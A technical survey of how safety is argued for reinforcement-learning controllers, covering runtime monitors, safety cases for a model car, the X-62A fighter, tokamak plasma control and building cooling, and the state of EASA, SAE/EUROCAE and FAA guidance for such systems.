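Some researchers base their safety argument mainly on a component that monitors the policy. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) uses several policies trained for the same task. If they disagree about what to do, the current state may be unlike those in training, and the machine can switch to a fallback.

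Disagreement can also be harmless, for example when an obstacle is straight ahead and the machine can pass it on either side. Eilers and colleagues therefore compare the variance of the votes in each state with the variance in the most similar familiar state. Suppose eight policies choose among four moves. If all eight agree, the votes are 8, 0, 0, 0 and the variance is 12. If they split evenly between left and right, the votes are 4, 4, 0, 0 and the variance is 4. If they spread evenly over all four moves, the variance is 0. The monitor raises no alarm at a left-right split if the familiar state also has a variance of 4, but it does raise one if the votes are spread evenly and the familiar state has a variance of 12, because the difference is then large.

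The team presents this monitor as one piece of evidence in a safety argument, and suggests looking for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong. For example, a monitor might miss an unfamiliar state or raise its alarm too late. Looking for defeaters addresses confirmation bias more directly than SAFE-RL's questions do, because somebody has to rule out each one. The team tested the monitor only in a gridworld, a simple simulated world of squares.

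A safety argument that relies on a filter, like the one for the braking car, should still hold if the policy changes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, says that, as far as its researchers know, nobody has stated precisely when this is true. It adds that a common way of certifying such systems violates the conditions this requires.

A new policy could weaken the evidence for an unchanged filter. For example, engineers might have measured a car's range-finder error while an old policy kept the car in the middle of the road. A retrained policy that drives close to shop windows might produce larger errors, and the filter would then brake too late. The filter's code and the written argument would be the same, but the sensor tests would no longer cover the states that the car reaches. Developers can reduce this problem by testing sensors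 across the whole operational domain and checking after each retraining that the new policy stays within the tested conditions.

### How the proposals compare

None of these proposals both sets a limit on the harm that exploration may cause on a real machine and gives a way to measure that harm. Those that come closest avoid the problem by training the controller in a simulator or on existing records. Published trials of these proposals have used only simulations, past records and self-assessment, although a separate team has written a safety case for a small Quanser car that ran on real hardware.

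| Proposal | Reward | Coverage | Exploration | Verification | Operation | How far tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS-RL, Imrie and colleagues | Recorded in a log | Data requirements and a training plan | Encouraged in the simulator, with no limit on harm | Independent tests and model checking | Integration tests and a behaviour log | One simulated vehicle, to stage 5 |
| Reconfiguration argument, Bragg and Habli | A challenge area | Not addressed | Suggests a simulated learning environment | Outside its scope | Main subject | Not tried |
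| SAFE-RL, Dearstyne and colleagues | No subgoal | Questions on training scenarios | No subgoal | No subgoal | Questions on overrides and human control | Three self-assessments, with answers to two questions published |
| RL-STPA, Senczyszyn and colleagues | New penalties for hazards found in tests | Disturbance tests in each phase | Not addressed | Tests only | Limits on operating conditions | One simulated drone, with results for one of three phases |
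| Sepsis safety case, Jia and colleagues | Training penalty for sudden dose changes | Criteria for selecting patients | Avoided by learning from records | Hazard rate on 2,160 test patients | A doctor decides | Past patient records, one hazard |
| Uncertainty monitor, Eilers and colleagues | Not addressed | Detects unfamiliar states | Not addressed | Not addressed | Main subject | Gridworld |

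## What evidence stands behind learned controllers already run on real hardware?

The safety case for the small Quanser car follows AMLAS, so it is the easiest hardware example to compare with Imrie and colleagues' simulated delivery vehicle. Learned controllers have also flown a fighter aircraft, shaped plasma in fusion experiments and run the cooling of commercial buildings. In those cases the developers published much less about safety, and it is often harder to tell what evidence they relied on.

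### A safety case for a model car

The Quanser QCar is a scale-model car for teaching and research, with a laser range-finder, cameras and an onboard computer. Yuan and colleagues installed on it a learned policy that drives the car across a four-way junction without traffic lights, where up to four cars can meet. Sivakumar (2024) then wrote a safety case for that policy in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*.

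The policy uses the range-finder readings and the car's state to estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A conventional controller steers the car along one of 12 fixed paths, so the policy's main safety decision is whether to slow down or go.

Yuan and colleagues trained their driving controller in the Gazebo simulator. A level-1 policy learned to drive among cars that follow preset moves, and a level-2 policy learned to drive among level-1 cars. The car under test used an adaptive policy that combines the two. The other cars in the tests ran level-1 (cautious) or level-2 (aggressive) policies, so the tests covered the kinds of driver used in training but not, for example, one who stalls in the middle of the junction.

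Sivakumar began with the hazard analysis that the automotive standard ISO 26262 requires. It rates each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the situation arises and by how easily people could control it. The analysis produced two safety goals: prevent collisions with other vehicles, and prevent unintended acceleration. The requirements that follow from them have three weaknesses:

- The car must avoid collisions with a success rate of at least 96%. That permits four collisions in 100 crossings, although the goal is to prevent them. Like the 10% in SR3, the number needs a justification.
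- No requirement deals with unintended acceleration directly. Sivakumar treats both goals as ways of avoiding collisions.
- One requirement forbids the car to cross first if its policy level is lower than the other cars'. The car does not know the other cars' levels, so it can only guess whether the rule applies.

Sivakumar applied only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS, on the grounds that the developers had already finished the data, training and verification work of stages 3 to 5. But finishing that work does not produce the evidence about it that those stages are meant to provide. Developers can recover some of this evidence afterwards by reading the reward and training conditions from the code and by carrying out stage 5, which needs only the finished policy and some new missions. Without these steps, the safety case contains no claims about the reward function or the coverage of training,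 and no independent tests.

The remaining evidence is four scenarios in which Yuan and colleagues varied the cars' policies and paths, and every car crossed safely. Sivakumar cites them to show both that the requirements are valid and that the installed policy meets them. Sivakumar's thesis describes them as hardware results in one place and simulation results in another, so a reviewer would have to ask whether a physical car produced them. If each scenario ran once, four successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as 47%. Showing a rate of at least 96% with 95% confidence would take 74 crossings without a collision, which model cars could probably complete in a day or two.

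The setting protected people. The cars are small, they drove in a controlled indoor area with nothing else in it, and the fastest preset speed for the other cars was 1.5 m/s. However, the written argument bases the whole safety claim on the policy. That does little harm here, but a team that copied the argument for a full-size car would have almost nothing to support it. Sivakumar also proposes a further phase, not yet carried out, to identify which parts of the safety case need revision after the policy changes.

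### A fighter aircraft with pilots on board

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft and fly under software control. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme on automated dogfighting. In December 2022 four teams flew their agents on it, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023 an agent was flying the X-62A against a crewed F-16.

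The agents learned in simulation. DARPA and the Air Force describe them as machine learning without giving each team's training method, so outsiders can't be sure that all of them used RL. At least one agent in the programme's earlier simulated competition used RL. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent that switches between policies, each specialised in one aspect of a dogfight.

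An error could make the aircraft collide with another in mid-air, hit the ground or overstress its airframe. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that safety pilots on board could disengage the agent independently, and that the teams practised defensive manoeuvres before trying nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft also has a safety trip system, a type of system that intervenes only when the controller exceeds a set limit.

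These protections let the teams update their controllers quickly. An official quoted in Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* credits the trip system with letting a team update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. During ACE, engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. DARPA also skipped a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. None of this would have been reasonable if the safety claim had rested on the policy, because each new version would have needed its own test missions first. The braking car's safety argument doesn't rest on the policy either, so it has the same advantage.

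The flights provide little evidence about the agents themselves. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, but the published accounts don't include how many dogfights there were, how often the automatic trips fired or how close the agents came to a limit. Even if all 21 ACE test flights were independent trials of one unchanging agent and none needed an intervention, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 13% of flights need one. The agents did change, and the team altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way.

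A safety pilot also offers less protection in a dogfight than in ordinary flight. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart. A pilot who waited until then to judge whether the agent would turn away would probably be too late, so pilots need to recognise a bad approach several seconds earlier. In separate flights in L-29 jets, DARPA put sensors on pilots to find out whether they trusted the AI while attending to other tasks. Too much trust is a safety concern as well as too little, because a pilot who trusts the agent too much may step in late.

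*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of an agent that has so far run only in simulation, describes the same problem for air traffic controllers. Decades of aviation research show that people who monitor automation instead of operating it gradually lose track of the situation. The case study proposes a trial in which a human controller approves every instruction, but warns that the controller may still drift into passive monitoring.

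### Testing the filter separately

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes later flights that tested a safety filter on the X-62A. The filter blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, it enforced limits on g-force, altitude and geographical position, and the pilot's deliberate attempts to break them all failed.

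These tests are better evidence than an agent that happens to behave well, because they gave the filter the dangerous commands it exists to correct. A safety argument could cite them for any policy the aircraft carried, with two reservations. A person supplied the dangerous commands, and a learned policy might change its commands faster than a person can move a stick. The limits in these flights also did not include distance to another aircraft, although collision was the most obvious danger in the dogfights.

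In April 2026 the Test Pilot School ran two more programmes on the X-62A. One tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The announcement reports no results for those rules.

The other programme replaced simulated target data with readings from a real infrared sensor. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had listed the lack of real-world sensors among the limits of earlier VISTA work. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent used the sensor to intercept a live T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. The company does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate cannot be calculated, and it does not state whether the agent learned by RL. A human safety pilot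 was on board every flight, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

### Plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that holds a very hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Its controller adjusts the current in a set of coils to keep the plasma in the right position and shape. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues reported that a policy trained in simulation did this on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, by turning raw magnetic measurements directly into coil commands.

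If control fails, the plasma can collapse suddenly and release its heat and current into the machine's walls. Staff stay out of the hall during an experiment, so the main risk is to expensive equipment. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), on an American tokamak, explains that instabilities can grow within milliseconds. No operator can react that fast, so protection during an experiment has to be automatic or built into the hardware.

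A policy that works from raw measurements skips the usual step of reconstructing the plasma's shape. This simplifies the controller but removes an intermediate result that engineers could check against limits. To support a safety case, engineers could restore the check by running the reconstruction separately as a monitor.

The published results concern the quality of control. The 2022 policy was less accurate than conventional control and took long to train for each new task. Tracey and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*. In simulation, they made the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurate and cut training time for new tasks by a factor of three or more. Experiments on TCV supported the simulation results.

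Accuracy matters for safety because a plasma that drifts from its intended shape may touch the wall, but measuring accuracy doesn't replace counting collapses. The natural comparison is between the learned and conventional controllers on the same kind of experiment. If 2 of 100 runs ended in a collapse with the old controller and 6 of 100 with the new one, chance could still explain the difference. A convincing comparison would need several hundred runs with each controller, which is hard to arrange on a research tokamak with many other users.

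In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang and colleagues (2025) built RL environments around a learned model of the plasma and used them to plan how to shut an experiment down. They used the machine to test their predictions as well as their controller, stating the expected result before the run ("predict-first"). Such dated predictions are valuable for a safety case because they show how good the simulator is, something that adjusting it after the run cannot show. A colleague at TCV also had to identify and debug a problem with radial control.

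*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites later RL work by other groups for tokamaks in the United States, South Korea and China. Not all of these studies are hardware tests, and one on the Chinese EXL-50U uses a simulator calibrated against experiments. A safety case for one tokamak also cannot simply rely on results from another, because each has its own coils and power supplies.

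### Cooling commercial buildings

Cooling is the case closest to ordinary commercial use. DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-management systems, ran a learned controller at two sites and reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One site was a university's cooling plant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the other as a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

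The system learned from recorded data, so it avoided most of the exploration on the plant that other methods need. The rooms could still become too warm, or the cooling machines could run outside their limits. The stakes are low on average. In a shopping centre, such failures mostly affect comfort and cost, but a clinic may have patients or medicines that need a steady temperature.

The survey separates two kinds of limit:

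- *Limits on actions* concern the commands themselves. The software can simply remove forbidden settings from the list, so the policy can never choose one, whatever it has learned.
- *Limits on observations* concern future sensor readings, such as the temperature an hour from now. The controller has to predict these, and it can be wrong.

Limits on actions can support a strong safety claim if engineers chose the right settings to forbid. Claims based on limits on observations, such as temperatures, need test results, because the controller has to predict whether a setting will break the limit. Suppose a controller makes a decision every five minutes and one prediction in 1,000 wrongly approves a setting that will break a temperature limit. It would approve such a setting about twice a week. That may be tolerable in a building, where rooms warm slowly and somebody can correct the setting,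 but the same error rate would not be tolerable in a dogfight.

The headline results are energy savings, which the developers measured with A/B tests comparing the new controller with the existing one on the same plant. The same tests could also show whether the new controller was at least as safe as the old one, if the developers recorded how often and for how long each broke a temperature limit.

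The survey treats the two sites as field experiments rather than evidence of a lasting roll-out. It also does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling system as RL until a public primary source confirms that it is. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) does call that system RL, but describes neural networks that predict the effect of each cooling action, after which the system selects the best settings within the safety limits. That description could equally fit predictive control with a learned model. Whether the system is RL affects what its safety case needs. A network that only predicts temperatures has recorded temperatures as its correct answers, so the original AMLAS would fit it fairly well.

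The review also lists other installations. In 2020, learned controllers took over the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in northern Europe after training in a digital copy of it. Another controller manages cooling across the network sites of TELUS, a telecommunications company. These installations are better evidence that such systems can operate for real customers than of how often they fail.

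### Failures without numbers

These accounts mostly mention hardware problems in passing. DARPA reports "some differences compared to simulation-based results" and no major issues, but does not list the differences. For a safety case, that list would be more useful than the statement that there were no major issues, because each difference is a place where the simulator was wrong and earlier test results may not hold.

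A four-legged robot trained with Eureka's reward failed to walk on real hardware. The failure had a plausible cause in the training, which engineers could check for in their next project.

A hardware programme could make its results more useful by publishing a log for each version of the policy that records the number of attempts, every intervention by a person or a filter, the margin to each limit, and any run the team stopped early. The X-62A programme probably recorded much of this, but unless such records are published, outsiders can't tell whether the trip system intervened every hour or never.

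### What carried the safety claim

| Case | What carried the claim | Published evidence about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Quanser car | The policy on paper, and low stakes in practice | Four scenarios without a collision |
| X-62A dogfights | A separate trip system and human supervision | Pilots never used the safety switch in the dogfights |
| X-62A intercepts | Human supervision, at least | 27 intercepts, with no number of attempts |
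| TCV plasma control | Low stakes for people, and probably automatic machine protection | Accuracy of the plasma's shape, and training time |
| Commercial cooling | Limits on commands, and a slow process that people can correct | Energy savings at two sites |

The entry for TCV is partly inferred from the speed of the instabilities, because the published results are about performance. The entry for the cooling sites combines two supports because limits on commands don't guarantee a safe temperature, and a slow process helps only if somebody is watching it.

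The written claim depended on the policy itself only for the model car, where a failure would do the least harm. For the aircraft, where a failure could kill, the teams made sure they did not have to trust the policy. This was sensible engineering, but it makes the most impressive demonstrations the weakest evidence that a learned policy can be safe by itself.

Ribeiro and colleagues propose four levels of certification for RL in aviation, based on the worst foreseeable outcome and on how much authority the policy has compared with a person. Taking the safety pilot out of the X-62A would give the policy more authority, so it would need stronger evidence even if its code stayed the same. The flights with pilots on board could contribute to that evidence only if the teams had recorded what the agent would have done if the pilot had not intervened. One way is to replay each intervention in the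 simulator, let the agent continue, and count how many runs end in a collision or a broken limit.

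## What do regulators and standards ask of reinforcement learning?

The four certification levels are a research proposal by Ribeiro and colleagues, who call their framework an initial one. A company that wants to put a learned controller on a civil aircraft in the European Union has to convince the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA has published its expectations for machine learning in stages and added RL only in June 2026, in a draft. The binding rules and the industry standard now in preparation both cover other kinds of learning first.

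### EASA's guidance up to 2024

EASA sets out its expectations in a concept paper meant to prepare for future rules. Issue 02, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, dates from March 2024. It covers supervised learning in depth and includes a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data, but it defines RL in only a few lines and leaves the subject to the next update.

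The main idea in Issue 02 is learning assurance. In conventional aviation software, engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. They can't do this with a trained network, so EASA asks for evidence that the developers found and corrected errors in the learning process. The network must also meet its requirements, work on new data and be robust. EASA says this evidence should cover the "data or scenarios" used in development. Scenarios would suit RL, but Issue 02 describes data management for data sets.

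Issue 02 also covers only two of EASA's three levels of automation:

- At Level 1, the system supports a person, who makes the decision and carries it out.
- At Level 2, the system may choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it fully and can override it at any time.
- At Level 3, the system has full authority. A person monitors it remotely (3A), or nobody is involved (3B).

If Senczyszyn and colleagues' delivery drone flew real missions without human supervision, it would be at Level 3B. Issue 02 would not cover it, both for that reason and because it learned by RL. An RL system that only advised a pilot would be at Level 1, but Issue 02 still has no objectives for RL.

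The third restriction concerns how much harm a failure could do. Aviation engineers give each component a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to D, where the effects would be minor. EASA will initially accept supervised learning on aircraft only up to level C. For unsupervised learning the limit is level D, partly because methods for predicting performance on new data are less mature. Performance on new data is also difficult to predict for RL, because the policy helps to determine which data it encounters. If EASA applied the same reasoning to RL, it would begin with components whose failure has minor effects.

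### Proposed Issue 03

On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds guidance on RL, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and Level 3. Many learned controllers need both the RL and the Level 3 guidance. The announcement does not describe the objectives for RL, such as what applicants should show about the reward function, the simulator, policy verification or in-service monitoring.

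EASA calls the draft an important "vector of exploration" and plans a consolidation phase, so an applicant who follows its RL objectives risks having EASA change them. Level 3 also raises the question of who is accountable once the system has authority, which better test evidence can't answer. In Issue 02, EASA considered accountability unaffected at Levels 1 and 2, but expected Level 3 to need special thought on this question.

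EASA's general expectations are easier to identify. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested questions an authority could ask an applicant. The questions are about AI in general, and the answers in this table are ones that developers of a learned controller could give.

| EASA's question, shortened | Possible evidence for a learned controller |
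|---|---|
| What is the task, where are the limits of the operational domain, and what should the system not be used for? | A declared operational domain, including limits that follow from the reward function |
| Does the validation evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge cases? | Random missions, separate trials for each known rare condition, and a search for failures |
| How did the developers select and label the data, and are they representative? | No labels exist, so simulator validation, a training plan and a record of the states visited |
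| How did they verify performance, generalisation and robustness? | Complete runs with the frozen policy, and proofs where the system is small enough |
| Is the human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations? | Measurements of how quickly a person can take over and how quickly the policy can cause harm |
| How will the operator detect drift and unexpected behaviour? | Logs of whole sequences of states, and counts of filter interventions and alarms |

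Most of these questions apply to RL, and only the one about data sets needs reinterpreting. But none of them covers the reward function, simulator accuracy or harm during exploration, so an authority that used only this list could approve a controller without knowing what its training had rewarded.

In the same paper, EASA suggests that an organisation may not need to qualify an AI-based tool if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but should qualify a tool whose outputs it relies on without such a check. Some developers train policies in a simulator that is a learned model. If they also cite test results from that simulator in the safety case, EASA's suggestion implies that they should qualify the simulator or check its predictions against the real machine.

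### Where the binding rules stand

EASA describes safety assessment as an existing mandatory practice whose principles stay the same when a system contains AI. The drone's developers would therefore have to identify how it could fail and what the effects would be, as they would for a controller written by hand. But there is no rule on how to show that the learned part is good enough.

EASA is writing rules for trustworthy AI in aviation under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02, which has no objectives for RL. EASA published the first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for comment on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications in response to the section of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. EASA expects the proposal to maintain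 the current level of safety and to allow AI in further areas of aviation later.

EASA's draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA intends to extend it later to RL and to knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the regulations for individual domains.

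Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, EASA's rulemaking system still listed it as awaiting responses to those comments, and the second proposal had yet to appear, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Even if EASA finished both on schedule, an aircraft with a learned controller would still lack a specific rule, because the second proposal would apply a framework that leaves out RL. The rulemaking follows an older version of the concept paper.

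### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

Aviation regulators often accept an industry standard as one way of meeting their rules. A joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE has been working on one for machine learning since 2019, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. The committee described its seventh draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

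The draft first issue of the standard excludes RL, which the committee plans to cover in a second issue. It covers only supervised learning, and only models that do not adapt in service. For aircraft, it goes no higher than level C, which is also EASA's limit. For air traffic systems, which have their own scales, it goes one level higher than EASA's Issue 02 allows, so an applicant could follow the standard and still have a component that EASA would not initially accept.

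The committee explains that it set the limit because supervised offline learning reduces risk by preventing online learning. That is a good reason to exclude a controller that keeps learning, such as Bragg and Habli's, but it does not apply to a frozen policy, which is as fixed after installation as a stop-sign detector. The better reasons to exclude a frozen policy are the difficulties of training and testing it, such as the lack of a correct action for each state.

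The draft also relies on performance thresholds, and the committee treats safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A second issue of the draft would have to set those thresholds for complete missions, as SR1 and SR3 do for the delivery vehicle, rather than for single outputs.

An applicant who trained a second network, by supervised learning, to copy the RL policy and presented the copy under the first issue would still have to show that the original policy behaves safely. The copy would have a label for every state, and the applicant could show that it matched nearly all of them. But the labels would be the RL policy's own actions, so any fault in the policy would count as a correct answer. Werner and colleagues' collision-avoidance networks are different because they copy a table of advice that engineers can examine separately.

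In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later listed ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The page also lists a separate report on RL considerations and gaps in the standard, due on 30 June 2027. A gap analysis usually comes before the requirements that fill the gaps, so an RL version of the standard is probably years away.

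### Road vehicles and the FAA

The equivalent document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes it as focused on safety over the whole life cycle of AI development and deployment. That description doesn't establish whether it includes requirements specific to RL, since a life-cycle process could in principle cover a learned controller without mentioning reward. The SAE document is an information report with no mandatory requirements, so a carmaker could use its methods but could not claim compliance with it as evidence of safety.

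Carmakers can also use the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, as Sivakumar did for the Quanser car, because its ratings do not depend on how the developers produced the controller.

The FAA has taken a different approach from EASA and learns from individual applications. It handles these through issue papers, which record how the agency will assess an unusual feature of a design. This approach neither includes nor excludes RL in advance. It could let a well-prepared applicant start sooner, but the next applicant can't look up the FAA's decision in published guidance.

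General US guidance is still under development. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reported in July 2026 that the FAA and EASA were adapting existing safety standards to AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 research project, describes autonomous flight control as a promising use but reports uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence.

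### What an applicant could rely on today

| Document or route | RL | Use to an applicant with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02 | Defined, without objectives | Basis for discussion of the parts that do not depend on the learning method |
| EASA Proposed Issue 03 | Included | Early view of what EASA may ask, subject to change |
| NPA 2025-07 | Planned for later | None specific to RL |
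| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Excluded | Model for documents and process only |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not settled by its life-cycle scope | Framework for organising the work on a road vehicle |
| FAA issue papers | Neither included nor excluded | Agreement on the terms for a single project |

EASA can refer to its concept paper in a certification review item, a document that sets out the terms for a single project. The UK has a similar route, the special condition, which adds requirements where the existing ones do not fit a new technology. UK CAA's *trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* is a special condition, and it states that parts of the specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for machine learning. These agreements take time to negotiate, so the applicant should approach the authority before training the policy. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges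 and warns that following Issue 02 of its concept paper does not guarantee approval.

The most defensible design bases its safety claim on conventional components, such as a hand-written filter and backup controller. Issue 02 leaves such components to existing guidance. ASTM F3269, the aviation practice for run-time protection, already describes a design of this kind.

In Issue 02, EASA asks for no reduction in assurance level for items inside a machine-learning constituent, its name for the bundle of hardware and software around a model. Engineers often lower the level of one component because another protects against its failure. Two networks that check each other inside one constituent would not qualify for such a reduction. The applicant should settle with EASA at the start whether a conventional filter outside the constituent could justify a lower level for the policy inside, because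 the design depends on the answer.

Basing the claim on the policy would be much harder. Under established guidance for large aeroplanes, a major failure, the kind that level C addresses, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by random trials alone, developers would need about 300,000 flight hours without a failure, or 34 years. They could run those hours in parallel in a simulator, but the claim would then depend on the simulator modelling such rare events accurately.

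### Where research and guidance differ

Researchers have proposed RL-specific requirements that go beyond EASA's published questions. Imrie and colleagues replace data sets with training and verification plans and require a record of the reward function. Ribeiro and colleagues want checks on sequences of actions, and Senczyszyn and colleagues use the hazards they find in tests to revise the reward. EASA could adopt any of these without changing its framework, since learning assurance already requires developers to find and correct errors in the learning process, such as a badly weighted collision penalty.

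Regulators ask for more than the research proposals do on almost everything around the policy. Issue 02 has chapters on human factors, information security and the competence of the organisation, and it requires recordings that support both continuous monitoring and accident investigation. It also treats explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system. Engineers and investigators need to know how the system reached its results, and pilots need timely, usable information. A policy that turns raw measurements directly into commands, like the tokamak controller at TCV, gives all of them little to examine. Among the research proposals, SAFE-RL comes closest to these concerns, with its questions about human control.

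EASA also adjusts its objectives to the assurance level and the level of automation. Ribeiro and colleagues do something similar with their four levels. AMLAS-RL requires the same documents for a parcel robot as for an aircraft, so any difference between the two cases has to come from the safety requirements and reviewers' judgement of what is sufficient.

The two sides differ most in the failure rates they accept. The delivery vehicle may collide on 10% of its missions, and Senczyszyn and colleagues accepted a wind in which one drone flight in 20 failed. Neither vehicle carries passengers, and a rate per mission does not convert directly into a rate per flight hour. Even so, a controller that failed once in 20 one-hour flights would fail 5,000 times as often as the guidance for large aeroplanes allows for a major failure.
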